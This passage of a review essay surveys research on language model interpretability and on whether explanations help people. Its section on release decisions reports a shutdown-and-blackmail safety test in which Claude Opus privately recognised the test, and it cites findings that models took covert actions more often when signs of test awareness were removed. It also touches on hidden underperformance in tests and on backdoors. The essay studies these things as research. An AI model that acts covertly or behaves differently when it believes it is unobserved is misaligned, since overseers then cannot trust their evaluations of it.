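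This is stronger evidence than most circuits have, because the explanation predicted an unexpected failure on inputs outside the original test. But the researchers chose three circuits to study in detail because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also concede that holding the rest of the network at its average is an imperfect test. Small circuits probably leave less room for rival explanations, but the GPT-2 results are a reason to look for them anyway.

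A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could make sense of a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. This partly answers Zednik's complaint that single parameters explain so little.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, a much larger increase than Steerling-8B's. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. They suggest building a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, to learn which mechanisms to look for in other models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which mark opened a quotation and translated that change to the ordinary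 model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second such experiment had a weaker effect, so the translation is promising but not yet a way to interpret a large model.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes a design between a single readable step and a fully readable model. It has several readable checkpoints along the computation, such as the refund amount in a customer-service system, with ordinary neural computation in between. Yang argues that a single layer of concepts shows too little of a computation with many steps. Yang also argues that full readability would limit a network too much, because a network that gave each concept its own direction could not represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Both arguments fit the results for Steerling-8B and the sparse models. But Yang has not trained a model,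 and nobody has a vocabulary of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose one. The Cyc project began writing such a vocabulary in the 1980s but has paused in recent years.

### Letting a language model write the rules

It is also possible to use a language model without letting it make the decisions. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have one write a short list of rules, and the rules then do the classifying. Their program, CLIPPER, repeats these steps:

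1. It draws up to 100 labelled examples, favouring those that the existing rules get wrong.
2. A language model reads them and writes one rule as a short piece of Python code.
3. CLIPPER scores the rule on all the training examples. If the rule is good enough, CLIPPER keeps it and gives it a weight.
4. CLIPPER changes the importance of the examples that the rule covers and starts again.

The weight of a rule is approximately

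$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the total importance of the examples that the rule covers correctly and $q$ that of the examples it covers wrongly. If $p$ is 0.20 and $q$ is 0.05, the weight is 0.69. CLIPPER then halves the importance of the correct examples and doubles that of the wrong ones, so the next rule concentrates on the mistakes. To classify a new case, it adds up the weights of the rules that apply, together with a default weight against. This involves no language model.

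The lists typically had between 5 and 14 rules. On tables of data, the best version of CLIPPER made fewer errors than CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three rules, at every training set size tested. On spam and sentiment tasks with 750 training texts, its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for a conventional rule learner that could test for the same words. This seems to be partly due to knowledge of the world, since errors rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in the tables with meaningless codes. These comparisons are with other readable methods, so they do not show how much accuracy the rules lose compared with a language model that reads each text itself.

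In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), AI agents design families of readable models that predict a number from tabular data. The researchers scored readability by giving a language model the printed form of a fitted model and asking questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a certain input. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation with a language model in place of the human participant. One of the new designs passed 71% of the tests and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, a powerful black-box model that passed 17%. The researchers wanted models that AI agents can read and did no experiments with people, so a person may find the same printout much harder to use.

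With both methods, the decision no longer depends on a black box, provided the task has a limited set of answers and there are examples to learn from. Suppose a psychologist has 10,000 written reasons for joining a pension scheme and wants to count those that mention the employer's advice. A dozen rules could sort them, and the psychologist could read the rules, correct them and check whether they make more mistakes on answers from one form than from the other. It doesn't matter how the language model produced the rules, because anyone can judge them directly.

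The same method does not explain why a language model chose "join". Rules fitted to real employees' choices would describe the employees, and rules fitted to the language model's choices would only imitate its outputs, like the decision tree described earlier.

### Many good models, but not many simple ones

Rudin expects that when many models predict about equally well on the same data, at least one of them will be simple. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the reasoning in more detail in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They assume that every complicated model has a simple neighbour, meaning a simple model with nearly the same outputs. If there are many good complicated models and they are far enough apart, each has a different simple neighbour, so there are many good simple models too.

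Their example uses 23 facts about each borrower to predict who will default on a loan. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, a decision tree with seven endpoints about 72%, and a two-layer additive model 73.8%. They attribute such results partly to noise. Nobody can foresee everything that makes a borrower default, so a complicated model tends to learn chance patterns in the training data that do not recur.

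There are two reasons to doubt that the argument carries over to text, even though text is noisy too. In Barolo's example, the most likely next word after "The study found that" had a probability of only 8%. First, in Madsen and colleagues' experiments, models of every type predicted text better as their size and training grew, over the whole thousandfold range, whereas on the loan data the neural network did no better than a tree with seven endpoints. Second, no known class of simple models comes close to a large language model on all kinds of text, so the assumption about neighbours has no support there, unlike in the case of a shallow tree that replaces a deeper one reading the same 23 columns. Rudin and colleagues limit the argument mainly to noisy tables and regard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as the clear choice for text.

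A weaker claim, that some language models are easier to interpret than others of equal ability, is more plausible. The matched pairs behind Steerling-8B support this for the last step of the computation. The sparse models support it for the whole computation, but only at a small scale, and they require far more computing.

Even where many good models exist, approximating one that has already been chosen usually involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, as Rudin and colleagues point out. The outputs of a fixed model are not noisy in the way that loan defaults are, so an approximation has no noise to ignore and loses accuracy with every detail it leaves out. Researchers who study a particular language model face this trade-off.

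## Whether explanations help people and institutions in practice

Barez and colleagues require that an explanation help the people who read it, and this is the one requirement of theirs that still needs evidence. Most studies of it use reasons the model itself wrote, since these are easy to obtain and need no access to activations. Few come close to testing explanations with experts doing their own work, the kind of evaluation Doshi-Velez and Kim valued most.

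### Predicting the model's next answer

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a forward-simulation test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question, such as "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?". They guessed once without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and once with it.

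With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth count the gain in accuracy as a benefit of explanations, but a difference this small could easily be chance, while the rise in confidence is much less likely to be.

The volunteers' comments help explain the result. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question, but it could mislead when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer. One volunteer used an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs to infer how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

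*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other language models predict its behaviour. Five models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how it would respond to altered versions of prompts that had led it to make mistakes or act oddly. Its ordinary explanations did not improve their predictions. After researchers trained it to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones worse, because the explanations confidently named changes that would alter the behaviour and were often wrong. It is unclear whether people are more like the weaker or the stronger readers. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model in the reader's role made the same guess as the volunteers only about 60% of the time.

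### Noticing flaws in written reasoning

A reader might still use an explanation to spot a bad answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 paid online workers. Each worker saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the model's reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

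Workers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the error-free texts, so the rate for missing steps was only 24 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Their trust in the system correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with its verdict. Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had no clear effect on workers' stated trust.

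Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a worst case, because readers cannot look up the right verdict. People may do better on factual questions. But their trouble noticing missing steps is worrying, because models also left out the real reasons for their answers in the planted-hint experiments. The workers could at least compare the reasoning with the picture, whereas a psychologist reading a simulated participant's reasons for joining a pension scheme has nothing similar that would reveal a missing cause.

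### Relying on the model only when it is right

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Everyone saw its answers, and three of the four groups of 20 also saw additional material.

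| What people saw besides the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model alone was right 60% of the time, so people's overall accuracy is 0.6 times the percentage of its right answers they accepted plus 0.4 times the percentage of its wrong answers they rejected. The model's explanations added 0.6 × 26.7 = 16 points by getting people to accept right answers and 0.4 × 20 = 8 points by helping them reject wrong ones. People with these explanations did better than the model alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

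The results were different for visual puzzles in which people had to infer a missing panel. In a study of 27 people, accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. In a follow-up with 100 people, no form of support was significantly better than the model's answer alone.

A likely reason for the difference is that an explanation of an LSAT answer is an argument the reader can check against the question, while an explanation of a visual puzzle describes patterns that are harder to check in words. If so, the LSAT explanations helped because people could judge the argument, and they would have helped just as much if the model had reached its answer another way. This kind of accuracy gain is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

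### Doctors with medical cases

Two studies tested experts on written cases rather than their own patients. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a medical journal's image quiz. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

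Part of that gain may come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps and in 15 when it did not, so a radiologist who always copied it would have gained 5 percentage points. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the explanations had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which the model's help made the most difference.

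Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that explanations help doctors catch the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when it came without. They did worst with a list of five diagnoses, following its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

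*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then with the system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

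The citations seem to have made physicians more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When physicians were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34.0% if they thought none did. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so someone already persuaded by a wrong answer may have read its sources generously. The experiment therefore cannot show that the citations changed their minds. Citations also do not describe the system's internal pathway. Chanda and colleagues note that an answer may not reflect the sources it cites, even when they look relevant.

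### Showing people a model's internals

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested explanations based on activations. ELIA is a web application that analyses OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It shows a circuit graph, as well as which words in the prompt influenced the output and which kinds of task the activations resemble. A second language model describes each diagram in plain English or German.

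Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three analyses. Novices got 95% right, students with some experience of language models 98%, and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant relation between experience and score, and suggest that the descriptions made the analyses easier for beginners. But no group answered without the descriptions for comparison, and the questions may have been easy. Students often relied on the person running the session for context, and the main circuit graph overwhelmed some of them.

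The questions tested whether students understood the analyses, not whether they could predict OLMo's next answer or find a fault in it. ELIA also checks its own descriptions against the data behind the diagram, and 87% to 100% of their statements passed, depending on the type of analysis. A description that passes can still mislead if the diagram misrepresents the model.

### Explanations that change a decision

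Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call work on a model's internals actionable if it leads someone to make a decision, outside interpretability research, that they would not otherwise have made. They ask how precisely a study states the decision and how well it has tested the benefits. This standard does not depend on whether readers feel they understand the model better. In the pension experiment, a psychologist might find that the model recalls published research on default options, and decide to discard its answers and survey employees instead. That finding would be actionable even if most of the pathway remained unknown.

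They do not expect all research to meet this standard at once, and they value early work on circuits because others could build on it. Some work has already met it:

- **A fault found.** Koh and Liang estimated how much individual training examples influenced a model, used this to find wrongly labelled examples, and improved its accuracy. Agia and colleagues used the same idea to identify demonstrations that were harming a robot's training. They matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original data.
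- **A behaviour corrected.** Casper and colleagues disturbed a model's internal representations during training, which removed backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.
- **Something learned from a model.** Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters.

Orgad and colleagues concede that such cases are a small fraction of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also object that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning (further training) often did better than methods that act on a model's internals, so a developer who only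 wants a more polite chatbot should probably try changing the prompt first.

### Internals in decisions about release

Examining a model's internals may be more useful where its behaviour is poor evidence, such as when it detects that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with the natural language autoencoders described earlier, which translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the translations helped to diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and that independent methods confirmed the findings.

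The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one of the tests, in which Opus learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, giving it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the translations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A refusal is weaker evidence of how a model would act in real use if the model recognises the test. The Decoder also cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took covert actions more often when researchers removed signs of test awareness from their reasoning, and less often when they added them.

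Reading what the model writes is simpler, but it would have missed most of this, since Opus seldom wrote that it was being tested. It may catch more in newer models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic says the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It adds that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured unspoken awareness of tests and also tried inhibiting the internal representations of it.

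Other parts of a release decision still depend on what a model can do in tests. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model cannot substantially help anyone make novel biological or chemical weapons, because its results differed only modestly from those of an earlier model and did not improve on several of that model's disqualifying weaknesses. Studying a model's internals can help show whether it was holding back in such tests, but does not replace them.

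### What clinicians need

A clinician usually wants to know whether advice about one patient depends on the right facts. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that recommends an unsafe drug. The model may have ignored an allergy in the patient's record or learned a false association in training. These faults need different repairs, but the recommendation alone does not show which occurred.

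Metzger and colleagues think that sparse autoencoders could help with such questions as tools for auditing a model afterwards, but not for validating its advice. Features for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart would make a diagnosis of heart failure easier to understand without confirming it. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer. Doctors would have to label the features and might disagree. One might label a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" as a heart attack, and another as unstable angina. Metzger and colleagues estimate that computing would cost $1,000 to $4,000 for one autoencoder and more than $10,000 for trying several designs.

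Other reviews from 2026 are similarly cautious. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* cites superposition and the difficulty of validating interpretations as models' behaviour becomes more complex. In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) rate the explainability of general language models as very low and conclude that clinicians must supervise their use. They give systems that retrieve and cite documents a moderate rating because users can trace the sources, although the dermatology study shows how a source can also mislead.

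Babu and colleagues also describe a lack of clinical trials, which better explanations would not fix. They cite a review that screened 4,609 papers on language models in medicine and found only 19 prospective randomised controlled trials. This lack matters most if Babic and colleagues are right that people trust drugs they don't understand because of the trials and institutions behind them. They add that understanding can also reduce trust. For example, if a simple and fully transparent formula for allocating organs penalised patients who drove red sports cars, anyone who read it would trust it less. That seems a good argument for transparency, since the penalty might otherwise go unnoticed.

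Clinicians can benefit from a model without seeing how it works internally. In a study that Babu and colleagues describe, pharmacists working with a language model found about 32% more drug-related problems in 91 prescribing scenarios than pharmacists working alone. The model alone did worse than the pharmacists. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that clinicians should at least learn how such models work in general, so that they are less likely to accept a fluent answer uncritically. This may make them more careful, but knowing how attention works in general does not explain why a model made a particular recommendation.

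Research on model internals is moving closer to clinical questions. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports locating where open-weight models represent clinical concepts, showing that the models use these representations, and improving the models' performance by targeting them. In the test with clinicians, two raters judged answers to public benchmark conversations without knowing how they were produced. The result is promising but still far from clinical use, since the test had only two raters and involved no patients.

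### Who may look inside a closed model

Orgad and colleagues point out that much of the research on model internals is motivated by worries about the most powerful models, but the companies that own those models keep them closed. Outsiders can therefore study them only as far as the owners allow.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would admit embedded assessors, including Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. They may publish their findings, subject to redaction. This lets outsiders check claims about a model's internals, but readers of a redacted report may be unable to tell how much a missing passage mattered. The arrangement is also little help to a psychologist who wants to know why a closed model chose "join", unless an assessor happens to study the same question.

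Access to a model's weights would not by itself settle the hardest questions for regulators. Even for open-weight models, Orgad and colleagues consider it largely unsolved whether anyone can credibly show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. If an organisation uses that output to make a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to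 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Orgad and colleagues read the Act as mandating explainability, but neither article requires a faithful account of the model's internal pathway. Suppose a bank rejects Steve's loan application after using a language model to help assess it. The bank could tell Steve that the model's assessment counted heavily and that his debts were the main element. If the model had responded to his postcode instead, this explanation would mislead him, and neither article requires a test that would expose the error. The bank could check by changing the postcode in the application and seeing whether the assessment changed, which requires no access to the model's activations.

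Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people and requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Scholars have argued that the regulation also contains a right to an explanation. Canada's Bill C-27, proposed in 2022, came closer to requiring an account of a model's decision pathway, since it would have required the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone could provide these for a model like ChatGPT.

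These rights belong to people affected by a decision. When a simulated participant ticks "join", that is not a decision about anyone, so a researcher cannot use these rights to make a company explain the answer.
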